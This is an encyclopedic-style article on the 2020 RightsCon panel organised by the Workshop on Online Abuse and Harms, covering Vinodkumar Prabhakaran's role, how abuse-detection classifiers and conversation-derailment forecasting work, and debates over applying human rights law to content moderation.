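# Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and the 2020 WOAH panel on online abuse and human rights

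## The workshop, the panel and Prabhakaran's part in them

In the last week of July 2020, four organisers of the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH) held a panel discussion at RightsCon, Access Now's yearly conference on human rights and digital technology. Online abuse means hate speech, harassment, threats and similar harmful conduct towards people over the internet. Most of the research at WOAH comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that builds systems to analyse or produce human language. One of the four was Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, a research scientist at Google. He was also first author of the six-page report on the panel, *Online Abuse and Human Rights* (Prabhakaran, Waseem and colleagues, 2020), which appeared that November.

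Prabhakaran helped organise the panel and write the report on it. He was not a panellist, and the report contains no remarks of his from the discussion. The organisers complained that papers at their own workshop and at the other leading NLP venues had mostly ignored human rights scholarship.

### How abuse detection worked around 2020

Large platforms receive far more posts than their staff can read, so by 2020 they relied on software for content moderation, a platform's rules and procedures for removing, demoting, labelling or leaving up what users post. Abuse detection uses NLP models to label or score messages as abusive, usually so that the platform can remove them or a person can review them. It typically involved four steps.

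Researchers collect messages and ask annotators to mark each one as abusive or not. Ona de Gibert and colleagues did this with thousands of sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, in a paper that Fišer, Huang and colleagues (2018) published in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Abusive Language Online (ALW2)*. Their annotators could choose whether to read the surrounding context before deciding. Labels can also be much finer than yes or no. Paula Fortuna and colleagues describe 5,668 Portuguese tweets that experts sorted using a hierarchy of 81 categories of hate speech, in *Proceedings of the Third Workshop on Abusive Language Online*, which Roberts, Tetreault and colleagues (2019) edited. Agreement between the annotators varied by category.

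Next, a model learns from the labels. A program turns the words of each message into numbers, combines them using adjustable weights and guesses the label. When the guess is wrong, the training procedure changes the weights slightly, and after enough rounds most guesses match the labels. The model learns only from the annotators' decisions, including their mistakes, and nobody gives it a definition of abuse.

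The trained model then gives each new message a number, often a toxicity score from 0 to 1 for how likely readers are to find the message toxic. Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, supplies scores of this type. A score of 0.8 is, roughly, an estimate that eight in ten readers would object. It doesn't measure how severe the message is.

The threshold, the score at which the platform acts, comes last. A site might delete everything that scores above 0.95 and send anything between 0.7 and 0.95 to human moderators. The choice of threshold matters because abuse is rare compared with ordinary talk. In an invented example, a site gets 100,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are abusive. At some threshold the model catches 900 of the abusive messages and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 99,000 harmless ones, which is 1,980. Fewer than a third of the 2,880 flagged messages are then abusive.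 If the site raises the threshold, fewer innocent people lose their posts, but more abuse gets through. In the volume that Roberts and colleagues edited, Wessel Stoop and colleagues tried to detect harassing players in the chat of the video game League of Legends, and found that the threshold should start low and rise as the conversation goes on.

These systems could score very well on their own test data. In the volume from Fišer and colleagues, Isuru Gunasekara and Isar Nejadgholi reached a ROC AUC of 0.9862, which is the chance that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. But in the same volume, Mladen Karan and Jan Šnajder compared simple models across nine datasets and found that they failed to generalize from one kind of data to another.

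Thomas Davidson and colleagues reported a worse problem in the volume from Roberts and colleagues. They trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data and tested them on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. With all five sets, the classifiers tended to mark the African-American English tweets as abusive at substantially higher rates. A platform using such a model could silence the people it wanted to protect. Researchers in the field had this result a year before the RightsCon panel.

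Human rights law has long dealt with the questions of who gets silenced and who decides. Human rights are entitlements that every person has simply as a person, and states have the primary duty to respect and protect them. The best-known list is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR), which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in December 1948. Its 30 articles include rights to life, liberty, security of person, work and education. Several bear directly on moderation: Article 7 on discrimination, Article 12 on privacy and attacks on a person's honour and reputation, and Article 19 on freedom of opinion and expression. The declaration is not a treaty, but two covenants of 1966 turned most of its content into law for the states that join them. When a platform deletes posts because a model's score passes a threshold, it affects the rights of the person under attack and the person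 who wrote the post, as well as the privacy of everyone whose messages the model scans.

### Prabhakaran and the workshop, 2017 to 2021

The workshop first met in Vancouver on 4 August 2017 as the Workshop on Abusive Language Online, also called the Abusive Language Workshop (ALW). It became WOAH in 2020. Its founders wanted it to be more than a technical meeting. In *The First Workshop on Abusive Language Online*, Waseem, Chun and colleagues (2017) counted law, gender studies and critical race theory among the fields it needed, and they gave every submission at least one reviewer from outside NLP. Prabhakaran, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, was a panellist at this first meeting. Margaret Mitchell of Google, later his co-author on the 2022 paper "A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI", was also on the panel.

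A year later he was one of the six organisers. The second edition met in Brussels on 31 October 2018, and submissions more than doubled, to 48, according to the organisers' introduction to *Second Workshop on Abusive Language Online* (2018). He joined Google that month. He was an editor of the proceedings in 2018 and in 2019, when the workshop met in Florence. In 2020 he was one of four organisers who signed the introduction to the proceedings, and in 2021 he edited *Proceedings of the 5th Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms* with Mostafazadeh Davani, Kiela and colleagues (2021).

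The workshop has since continued without Prabhakaran as an organiser. *The Sixth Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms* (2022) lists him only on the programme committee, which reviews submissions. WOAH's call for its tenth edition, which gives the date as 29 October 2026, names seven organisers. One is Zeerak Talat, who helped to found the workshop and co-wrote the 2020 report under the name Zeerak Waseem.

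Some of Prabhakaran's earlier work relates to the panel's subject. He co-wrote a 2017 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that used NLP on police body-camera footage from Oakland, California, and found racial disparities in how respectfully officers spoke to people. The study used NLP to show an institution treating people unequally, rather than to filter what people write. Also in 2017, he and four colleagues won $175,000 from CrowdFlower, a data-labelling company, for a project on civility in online communication.

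A United Nations meeting in November 2019 links Prabhakaran more directly to human rights. According to its programme, *Human rights-based approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2019), it took place on 13 November at the Palais Wilson in Geneva, as part of three days on the governance of data, AI and human rights. Prabhakaran spoke there on a panel about transparency, access to information and accountability. He had therefore met the phrase "human rights-based approach", in a form close to the title he and his co-authors later used, eight months before RightsCon, so the 2020 panel cannot have been where he first came across the idea.

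### The session at RightsCon

The organisers of WOAH chose social bias and unfairness in abuse detection as their theme for 2020. They also wanted more contact with civil society, meaning charities, campaign groups and other organisations that are neither government nor business, so they opened a separate track for reports from such groups. Only three of the 53 submissions came from civil society, according to the four organisers' introduction to *The Fourth Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms* (2020). The panel at RightsCon was also part of this effort, as a way to reach campaigners who might not come to an NLP workshop.

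Access Now had planned to hold RightsCon 2020 in San José, Costa Rica, but the pandemic pushed it online for the first time, from 27 to 31 July, with free registration. In its *RightsCon Online Outcomes Report* (2020), Access Now counts 309 sessions and 7,681 participants from 157 countries, up from 2,979 participants in Tunis the year before. Civil society was the largest group, at about 41 per cent of participants.

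The WOAH panel, titled "Tackling Online Abuse: Bridging the Gap between Human Rights and Computer Science", was one of many RightsCon sessions on related matters. The conference filed it under "Cross-topics", though Access Now later picked it out as a highlight of the track on AI. The session list from RightsCon (2020) has a separate track on content governance, disinformation and online hate, with sessions on appeals against moderation decisions, oversight of censorship and managing harassment.

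Besides Prabhakaran and Waseem, who was then at the University of Sheffield, the organisers were Bertie Vidgen of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and Seyi Akiwowo. Akiwowo founded Glitch, a British charity that campaigns against online abuse, and she moderated the session. There were three panellists:

- Maria Y. Rodriguez, of the University at Buffalo, works in social work and computational social science. She also gave a keynote at the WOAH workshop that November.
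- Caroline Sinders is a designer and researcher who has worked on online harassment. She had been on the workshop's programme committee in 2018, when she was at the Wikimedia Foundation, the body behind Wikipedia.
- Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, a computer scientist at Cornell University, studies how conversations develop, including how to tell in advance that one may turn toxic.

Two of the three, then, had ties to the workshop in one year or another.

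The organisers sent the panellists three questions beforehand: what are the main challenges in tackling online abuse, what are the blind spots of algorithmic methods, and what keeps computational research and human rights scholarship apart? Each panellist had to answer at least one in an opening statement of 10 to 15 minutes. The audience then had 15 minutes for questions, which were sorted and passed to Akiwowo as they came in. These timings add up to a session of 45 minutes to an hour.

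Prabhakaran and colleagues put attendance at 113, including the seven organisers and panellists, which leaves an audience of 106. The introduction to *The Fourth Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms* describes an audience of "over 100 human rights scholars and activists". That is probably a slight overstatement, because RightsCon also drew companies, governments and the press, and nearly every listener would have had to be a scholar or an activist to reach 100.

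### How the organisers wrote it up

The report summarises the themes of the panel discussion. Prabhakaran and colleagues transcribed the recording with automatic software and corrected the text by hand. They then coded it inductively, noting topics as they read and grouping them as patterns appeared, rather than starting from a fixed list of categories. The organisers kept the somewhat more than two dozen topics that panellists had brought up at least twice. Over several rounds, they refined and merged these into four themes: problems in tackling abuse, solutions, "meta considerations" (who does the research, and whether NLP is the right tool at all) and the wider "ecosystem" of platforms, users and governments. The published version has 14 short headings under the four themes.

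This is a reasonable way to summarise an hour of talk, but it gives weak evidence about the field. There were only three panellists, and both of the mentions required for a heading could come from the same person. A heading is therefore best read as a sign that at least one panellist thought the point worth repeating. For example, the list of different forms that harassment takes comes from Sinders alone, and the warning against training models on old data comes from Rodriguez alone. The organisers do not say how many people did the coding or whether a second reader checked it.

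The organisers were also analysing their own event. They had picked the speakers and written the questions, all three of which were about problems (challenges, blind spots and barriers), so the discussion was likely to turn up shortcomings. They were not neutral about the result, because they had hoped the session would produce, among other things, a "human rights based critique of computer science research practices". Akiwowo's position is the oddest, since she organised the session, moderated it, co-wrote the report and is one of the people whose remarks are analysed in it. This does not make the summary wrong, but it does mean that the four themes are partly the organisers' own view of their field. They half concede this in a footnote, where they write that the views in the report are not necessarily those of all the panellists.

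Prabhakaran and colleagues wrote that the November workshop had set aside one hour to discuss the report and the panel further. The printed programme of *The Fourth Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms*, for 20 November 2020, lists a 20-minute slot, from 19:00 to 19:20 UTC, as the last item before the closing remarks.

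## What the participants argued

Prabhakaran and colleagues record no open disagreement between the speakers, but some of the speakers' wishes are in tension. They wanted platforms to understand conversations better and step in sooner, while also worrying about surveillance.

### Sinders on context and the forms of harassment

Caroline Sinders argued that the same words can be harassment from one person and harmless from another, and that software has no obvious way to account for this. "How do you code context?" she asked. The speaker's power matters, so a remark by Donald Trump as President has different implications from the same remark by Trump as a candidate. Time and place matter too, as she showed with Pepe the Frog, who began as a well-liked character in a stoner comic, became a mascot of the American far right, and was later used as a friendly symbol by protesters in Hong Kong. A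 model trained on American posts from Pepe's far-right period would misclassify the protesters' posts.

Harassment also comes in different forms. Sinders asked whether the target knows the harasser, how many people are on each side, whether the senders coordinate, whether they use one platform or several, and whether the harassment continues offline.

A model that scores one message at a time doesn't measure the combined harm of messages from many senders. Suppose 500 accounts each send the same woman one mild message on the same evening, something like "nobody asked you", and the model gives each message a toxicity score of 0.3. A platform that removes only messages scoring above 0.8 would leave all 500 up. Lowering the threshold below 0.3 would catch them, but it would also catch a huge amount of ordinary grumbling between other people.

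Counting messages per recipient would help, but it would also flag someone whose joke had gone viral. The platform would still need to work out what the messages mean and whether the accounts are coordinating. If the senders spread over five platforms, each company would see only 100 messages.

### Tests of the context claim

Researchers have tested part of Sinders's claim by showing annotators a message with and without the conversation around it. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020), published in the month before the panel, reported a small effect. Two separate groups judged 250 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the title of the discussion and the previous comment. The verdict differed for 13 comments (5.2 per cent), of which nine were judged toxic only with the context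 and four only without it. The paper's examples of hard cases include "Great argument!", which looks like praise unless the reader sees that the previous comment calls someone "inherently stupid".

Most Wikipedia comments are harmless with or without context, which lowers the five per cent figure. The annotators who saw the context called 16 comments toxic, nine of which the other group had missed. So context made the difference for more than half the comments a moderator would care about. These numbers are tiny, though, and with three judgments per comment in each group, some of the changes may only reflect disagreement between annotators.

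Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) cited the panel's claim at the start of *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, but found a larger effect in the opposite direction. They had crowdworkers label 8,018 tweets with the earlier tweets in the thread visible, and about three months later had the same pool of workers label them without that context. The workers labelled 1,472 tweets (18 per cent) abusive when they saw only the tweet, and 800 (10 per cent) when they saw the thread. Swearing seems to explain much of the difference. The correlation between profanity and the "abusive" label was 0.77 without the thread and 0.39 with it, as the thread often showed friends joking.

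*Graphically Speaking* (2025) cites these two results together as evidence that context has complicated effects. The choice of material probably explains some of the difference. A random sample of Wikipedia comments contains few that look toxic, so context can show that only a few are harmless but has more chances to reveal hidden toxicity. The Twitter sample already had many apparently abusive messages. The Twitter result is more worrying for anyone whose posts a platform might delete, because nearly half of the tweets that looked abusive on their own seemed acceptable in their thread.

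Models have gained much less from context than people have. Pavlopoulos and colleagues labelled another 20,000 comments, tried several ways of feeding the previous comment to a classifier, and found no evidence that this helped. A follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), suggests that posts whose meaning depends on context are so rare that any improvement doesn't show up on an ordinary test set.

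Menini and colleagues measured their classifiers by F1, which combines the share of flagged messages that are abusive with the share of abusive messages that the model flags (1 is perfect). Their best model scored 0.893 on tweets without context and about 0.76 on tweets with it. The labels changed along with the input, so the lower score doesn't prove that context confuses models. A model that relies mostly on swear words will score well when annotators also judge tweets mostly by their swear words.

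Other results are mixed. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists studies in which article titles, usernames or earlier comments raised F1 by two to six points out of 100, and others in which extra context made no difference or lowered performance. In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (November 2026), Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen tested four models on 7,388 pairs of English and Danish comments. The best model averaged 82.0 with the previous comment and 81.6 without it, while another scored two points lower with it.

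Sinders was right about how people judge messages, but adding the previous message has so far done little to improve the software. The experiments also cover only a narrow part of what she meant. Neither labelling study varied the speaker's power or country, and a model could not learn from earlier tweets that the writer has since become President.

### Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil on acting before the attack

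Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil argued that abuse detection can come too late, because the target may have read an abusive message before the platform finds and deletes it. As an alternative, he described forecasting which civil conversations will turn hostile.

He had introduced this task two years earlier with Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Conversations Gone Awry*. They used Perspective's toxicity scores to pick out Wikipedia discussions that began politely, and asked crowdworkers to confirm which ones ended in a personal attack. They then matched each of those with a discussion that stayed civil on the same talk page, so that the topic would not reveal the outcome. This left 1,270 conversations.

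The model received only the first comment and first reply from each conversation in a pair, and predicted which conversation would end in an attack. Using signs of politeness and the type of opening remark, it was right 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding toxicity scores raised this to 64.9 per cent. Human volunteers were right 72 per cent of the time on a sample of 100 pairs. Direct questions and sentences starting with "you" were more common before attacks, while greetings, thanks and hedges such as "it seems" were more common in conversations that stayed civil.

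After every comment, later systems estimate the probability that the conversation will end in an attack, and raise an alert if it passes a threshold. In *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025) compared 13 models on 19,578 conversations from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people debate their opinions. Half of the conversations ended with a comment that moderators removed for rudeness or hostility. The best model, Gemma2 9B, classified 71.0 per cent of conversations correctly, and its correct alerts came about four comments before the removed comment on average. It raised a false alarm in 34.2 per cent of the calm conversations. When the researchers hid everything except the latest comment, accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, which is another sign that models make little use of context.

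Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) targeted false alarms in *Wait! There's a Way Out*. They first had nine volunteers read conversations one comment at a time and decide when to raise the alarm. By the second round, the volunteers raised false alarms in 15.6 per cent of calm conversations, compared with 36.2 per cent for the model on the same sample. The volunteers seemed to sense when an argument was about to cool down.

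Kim and colleagues built a rough version of this into their software. When the forecast passes the threshold, the system generates ten possible next replies and waits if at least eight of them would bring the forecast back down. On the full test set, this cut the false alarm rate from 34.3 to 26.7 per cent and left accuracy unchanged at 70.9 per cent. But it also caught fewer of the conversations that ended in attacks, 68.4 per cent compared with 76.1 per cent before.

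All of these tests use equal numbers of hostile and calm conversations, but real forums rarely have such an even split. If 50 conversations in 1,000 ended in an attack, then at the rates Kim and colleagues report, the system would catch about 34 and raise about 254 false alarms, so only 12 per cent of its alerts would be right. That might be tolerable for a private hint to the person typing, but it is far too low for locking a discussion or punishing anyone. Gemma2 9B is a small model from 2024, and stronger models may do better.

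*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares toxicity labels from seven language models, used in place of human annotators, with the majority votes of crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments and five other collections. The models tended to label text toxic just for addressing someone as "you". A researcher who relied on these labels could wrongly conclude that a conversation was escalating when people had only started replying to each other.

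Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil raised a related concern about punishment. He argued that bans suit serious and repeat offenders, but that some offenders are "regular people" who misbehaved once or a few times. In *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019), he and Chang had followed 6,026 Wikipedia editors after a first temporary block. Moderators never blocked 47.7 per cent of them again, although some of those editors had left Wikipedia. Longer blocks were associated with more departures and no fewer repeat offences. Editors who apologised reoffended less often, and those who thought the block unfair reoffended more often.

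These are correlations, and not all of them support leniency, since 38.5 per cent of the editors were blocked again within six months. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil also said that if Facebook or Twitter leaves abuse up, some groups may no longer feel safe enough to speak there.

His example of a simple remedy came from a 2011 study by Aaron Halfaker and colleagues. Prabhakaran and colleagues write that experienced Wikipedia editors saw a fixed message when they dealt with newcomers that encouraged them to help the newcomers fit in. The 2020 report gives no figures for the effect. The approach is attractive because no model has to judge what anybody wrote. Sinders similarly suggested that a person could join the conversation and talk to the offender. She and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil were uneasy about having bots argue back, on ethical grounds and because it would be hard to do at scale.

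### Rodriguez on old data, surveillance and who decides

Maria Y. Rodriguez questioned the data behind all these models. Researchers train them on old messages and apply them to new ones, assuming that "the future will look like the past". She thought this assumption was reasonable in demography, where populations change fairly regularly, but often wrong for how people talk online.

Current work still has this problem. The English training data for the classifier that Dencker and colleagues released in November 2026 consists of comments posted in 2019 or earlier. Forecasting models have a similar problem when they are applied in new places. This supports Rodriguez and Sinders, who both said that training data often doesn't represent the communities where platforms use the models.

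Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026), in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, trained a standard language model on conversations from the forum ChangeMyView. It had an average F1 of 65 on other conversations from that forum. The same kind of model scored 49 on ChangeMyView after training on Wikipedia, and 35 after training on GitHub, a site where programmers work together. Random guessing scores 50.

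The transferred models still ranked conversations by risk somewhat better than chance, so part of the drop came from alert thresholds that no longer fitted. The past is therefore some guide to the future, and Rodriguez overstated her case when she said that researchers can "in no way" assume that it is. She didn't want to abandon models altogether, and cited the political scientists Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart for the view that mathematical models of language are always wrong but can still be useful.

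Her point about surveillance is harder to answer. She said that any intervention applied at scale needs surveillance, so there will always be a trade-off with privacy. Forecasting needs more surveillance than responding to complaints. A platform that waits for complaints needs to read only the reported messages, while a forecasting system has to read every comment in conversations that are still civil, most of which will stay that way, and reassess the participants each time. The kind of context Sinders described would require still more information: who the writer is, how the writer knows the target and, for a campaign across several platforms, data that the companies would have to share. A more accurate model wouldn't reduce the loss of privacy, since it would read just as much.

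How much the loss of privacy matters depends on where the system runs and who receives the forecast. A program that reads private messages would take away far more privacy than one that reads Wikipedia talk pages or ChangeMyView, which anyone can already read. Tran and colleagues describe a tool called ConvoWizard that shows the forecast to the people in the discussion, who can then reword a reply before posting it. That seems better than alerting a moderator about people who have not yet broken a rule.

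Kim and colleagues warn that unnecessary interventions could disrupt legitimate disagreement or suppress minority views, and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil told the panel that others could use monitoring technology for different purposes. The case for early intervention is therefore fairly good in public forums, when it takes the form of a hint that the writer can ignore, but weak in private messages.

Rodriguez thought engineers should not settle such trade-offs alone. She compared social media to the printing press, which spread literacy and civic engagement but also helped cults and certain political movements grow. She argued that if social media is the new public commons, the main question about moderation is what civil society agrees it should be for, and technical feasibility comes second. She did not explain how people who disagree about free speech would reach that agreement, or what a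 platform should do in the meantime.

She said that too many researchers try to improve a model's performance without asking how and why abuse happens, and that they should have people from the affected communities on their teams. This could help with tweets like the joking ones in the study by Menini and colleagues, since somebody who talks that way with friends might recognise the banter without needing the whole thread.

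### Akiwowo on reports, reviews and life offline

Seyi Akiwowo, the moderator, spoke mostly about what happens around and after the abuse. She described a "continuum of violence" in which offline behaviour is likely to show up online. The following month she gave a keynote at a Web Foundation (2020) meeting on the growing online abuse of women during the pandemic.

The panel supported the link with examples rather than measurements, and some of them were weak. Rodriguez mentioned Kanye West's announcement that he would run for US President, and suggested that his campaign rhetoric might lead some African Americans not to vote. That would be a real harm, but it is a guess about voters, and it stretches the idea of online abuse. Sinders gave a better example, doxing, which means publishing someone's private details, such as a home address. Doxing can bring strangers to the victim's door, even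 though the person doing it may give no warning and the message may contain nothing that a toxicity model would flag.

Akiwowo also objected to how platforms use reports from their users. People who report abuse, often activist groups, do unpaid work that helps very profitable companies improve their models, and the companies are often not open about it. This complicates the privacy argument, because relying on reports means less monitoring but puts the work on the people under attack. The woman with 500 messages might have to report each one. Sinders wanted platforms to explain how they decide on reports. Useful details would include how many reports they receive, what action they take, and how much time and information each moderator has.

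After a homicide, public bodies may hold a long case review to establish what happened and who failed to act. In her most original proposal, Akiwowo asked why nothing similar follows when somebody suffers grave harm on a platform. Such a review would suit the 500-message case well, because the reviewers could look at the whole sequence, including other platforms and events offline. It would come too late for that victim, and it would work only if companies handed over their records. She thought that academics, policymakers and civil society could together press for such accountability.

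## What the report asked of researchers, and what followed

The panellists found many problems with abuse detection, but the argument for connecting it to human rights comes from the organisers. Prabhakaran and colleagues make this argument in the introduction to the 2020 report and return to it in their closing discussion.

### The organisers' case for human rights

They thought NLP research on abuse needed a value system, and that human rights could provide one, along with ready-made concepts and theories. They expected human rights to also help researchers understand what is at stake in both the abuse and the attempts to stop it, and help engineers talk to the groups who suffer it.

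When researchers report a model's accuracy, a missed death threat, a missed insult and a harmless joke wrongly flagged each count as one mistake. In terms of the UDHR, the stakes are very different. The threat endangers somebody's security, while deleting the joke interferes with somebody's freedom of expression. If the model flags more jokes from speakers of African-American English, it also discriminates.

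Prabhakaran and colleagues expected human rights scholars and campaigners to gain too, by learning what NLP tools can and can't do. The panellists agreed that the two fields lacked a common vocabulary, but the report doesn't record any of them proposing human rights as that vocabulary. The organisers called a rights-based approach a "promising" way to bridge the divide, but added that it may not be the only one and asked for a wider range of perspectives.

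### Four recommendations

Prabhakaran and colleagues then named four areas where NLP researchers could improve their work immediately. Suppose a team is building a classifier for abuse against women on local councils. By default, the team would collect tweets that mention the councillors, pay people to label each one, train a model and publish the F1 score.

The organisers complained that datasets usually contain only the language, without the political setting, the speaker or the audience. The team would therefore keep the threads and dates, and label whole episodes as well as single messages. It would record whether many people were attacking one councillor, whether they coordinated and whether anything happened offline. It would also look for events that set off a wave of abuse, such as a vote on a housing scheme, and trace how the abuse spread. This is probably the most expensive of the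 changes, because the team couldn't learn about offline events, such as a stranger coming to a councillor's door, from tweets alone.

The organisers also complained that the field mostly builds tools to find offensive text. They wanted more work on early intervention and on counter-narratives, which are replies that challenge the abuse. They also wanted researchers to think about misuse and to check whether a system would work outside the laboratory. For example, a research team might compare its classifier with a scheme for supportive replies, and consider whether a council could use the same software to find its critics. But the organisers wrote that merely showing awareness of such concerns would be a substantial help, a low bar that a paragraph at the end of a paper would meet.

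They also warned against treating NLP as the only answer, and asked researchers to work more closely with affected groups and other users. That would mean talking to the councillors before deciding to build anything, since they might prefer to have a member of staff read their inbox.

Finally, the organisers wanted people outside the field to understand these systems and their limits. They suggested more interpretable models, more openness about hidden assumptions, and explanations in ordinary language. The team could say, for example, that its labellers never saw the threads, or that all its tweets came from one election campaign.

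All four recommendations are sensible, but none of them depends on human rights, and a researcher could follow them without having heard of the UDHR.

### What the rights argument left out

The thematic analysis, which takes up about half of the report, doesn't contain the words "human rights". Prabhakaran and colleagues don't name an article of the UDHR anywhere in the report. This is odd, because one of the three questions they sent the panellists was about the barriers between computational research and human rights scholarship. The choice of speakers may partly explain this, since a social work scholar, a designer and a computer scientist were unlikely to discuss treaty law unprompted.

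The recommendations can conflict. Gathering more context means more surveillance, and removing a post may protect one person but silence another. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that platforms must balance intervention against privacy, but they don't explain how.

A month after the report came out, three researchers at the National Research Council Canada addressed more of this problem in *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020), which reviewed the field under eight principles. Abuse detection should respect privacy, treat groups fairly, be secure and explainable, and stay under human control. Someone should be accountable for its effects, and its developers should act professionally and promote human values. The list comes from a Harvard study of 36 documents on AI ethics by governments, companies and other bodies.

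Kiritchenko and colleagues address the conflict between free speech and equal dignity, arguing that the two often support each other because people who face constant threats stop speaking. That is a good reason to act against threats, but it doesn't settle what to do about a nasty post that doesn't stop anyone from speaking.

Their practical suggestions are more useful, because some of them avoid the choice between deleting a post and leaving it up. In one proposal, software quarantines a message that looks abusive and warns the sender and the recipient. The recipient sees an estimate of how severe the message is and decides whether to open it. This works when the harm comes from reading the message. It wouldn't stop doxing, where the danger comes from other people learning the victim's address, because those people would click through the warning.

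They also describe technical ways to reduce surveillance. In federated learning, people's messages stay on their own devices, and each device sends back only changes to the model's weights. Another technique uses encryption to check private messages for hate speech. These methods partly address Rodriguez's worry that every intervention at scale requires surveillance, although software would still screen what people write in private.

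Kiritchenko and colleagues cite a study by Ishaan Arora and colleagues as an example of working with affected groups. Arora's team interviewed women journalists about harassment on Twitter and involved them in collecting and labelling the data. The study appeared in the same 2020 proceedings as the panel report, so it can't have been a response to the report's recommendations. A revised text of Kiritchenko and colleagues' survey, which includes work from 2021, cites the report in support of working with social scientists, human rights activists and others.

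### A test for restricting speech

Human rights law already had a method for the conflicts that the organisers left open. In October 2019, nine months before the panel, David Kaye (2019), in *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression*, applied it to online hate speech. Kaye was then the United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, an independent expert who reports to the UN. His starting point was Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the two covenants of 1966. Under it, whoever restricts speech must justify the restriction by meeting three conditions:

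- **Legality:** the rule is precise and public, gives people notice and doesn't leave the authorities unlimited discretion.
- **Legitimacy:** the restriction protects the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals.
- **Necessity and proportionality:** the restriction is necessary for that purpose and is the least restrictive way to achieve it.

The covenant binds states, not companies, but Kaye extended the test to platforms through the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under this non-binding 2011 standard, companies should avoid infringing people's rights and should remedy the harm they cause. Kaye pointed out that platforms have more options than governments and can often do something milder than deleting a post, such as labeling it, slowing its spread, stopping its author from earning money from it, or making it harder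 to share.

Suppose a platform wants to lock discussions that a model predicts will turn hostile. To satisfy legality, it would need a published rule saying that it may lock a discussion before anyone has done anything wrong. Protecting the participants would be a legitimate aim. But the plan would probably fail on necessity, because a private hint to the writer restricts speech much less, and the platform would have to show that hints don't work. The model's many false alarms would also count against the plan, since each one would lock a calm discussion.

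Kaye also draws on the Rabat Plan of Action, in which UN-convened experts listed six factors for deciding when incitement is serious enough to be a crime: the social and political context, the speaker's status, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the speech, its reach, and the likelihood of harm. Kaye thought companies should consider the same factors, though less strictly than a criminal court would. The list covers much of what Sinders meant by context. It doesn't include a way for a programmer to measure intent, but it would have given the organisers a better starting point for a dataset than a general request for more context.

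NLP researchers could also help with the test. Kaye cites the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad, who proposes that a company first look for tools that don't interfere with speech, then choose the least intrusive of the remaining tools, and then check that it achieves its goal. That last step needs experiments. For instance, a researcher could measure how much abuse a target still receives when a platform adds warnings to posts instead of deleting them.

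### How much international law can settle

By 2021 many academics and campaigners agreed with Kaye, and large platforms had begun to endorse human rights law. In *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, the legal scholar evelyn douek (2021) suspected that companies were so willing to endorse it because it would hardly constrain them and would leave them "extensive discretion in many if not most hard cases".

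One of Kaye's own examples supports this. He considers a company that bans a derogatory term for an ethnic group, although human rights law wouldn't restrict the word on its own. Kaye doesn't object to the ban, but wants the company to explain it in terms of human rights law. A company could therefore use the language of rights to defend either banning the word or allowing it. Scale is also a problem, and douek doubts that platforms could assess each disputed post individually, even if they did so only on appeal.

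The article is a sympathetic critique, and douek grants that human rights law has uses. It can help a company resist censorship, as when Facebook invoked it against the Thai government's order to block a million-member group that criticised the king. It can also give people a common vocabulary for arguing about rules, even when they disagree about the answers. The organisers' hope for a shared language is therefore still fairly reasonable. Their hope for a value system is less so, because a team that has to label the derogatory term still wouldn't know which label to choose.

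Di Stefano (2025), in *International human rights law in content moderation and the risks of 'misdiagnosing' its limits*, replies that such criticisms are often "overblown" and not unique to content moderation. In her view, the critics rely on the traditional view of international law as governing relations between states, and so mistake a change in the law for a failure of it. Her main evidence is that the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, has applied human rights law in every decision she covers.

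She also argues that companies are responsible for dealing with more than the speech that international law prohibits. The law generally protects false statements, for example, but disinformation can still damage people's rights during an election or an epidemic, so platforms should deal with it. That is a fair reading of the Guiding Principles, but it leaves more decisions to companies, which was douek's complaint. The fact that other areas of international law are also vague does not help a moderator with a difficult post. The Oversight Board is a stronger answer because it explains its decisions publicly and others can criticise them, though it can hear only a tiny share of disputes.

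On hard cases, douek has the better argument. The three-part test is more useful for ruling out excessive remedies, such as locking calm discussions, than for deciding which words count as abuse. That is still very useful to NLP researchers, because they often publish a detection model without saying what a platform should do with its output.

### The workshop in 2025 and 2026

WOAH has not become a human rights workshop. Its theme was "Harms Beyond Hate Speech" for 2025 and "Ten Years of WOAH" for 2026. None of the 38 abstracts in the Association for Computational Linguistics' *Proceedings of the 9th Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH)* (2025) contains the words "human rights". Abstracts are short, so some of the full papers may discuss rights, but evidently no author thought them important enough to mention in the abstract.

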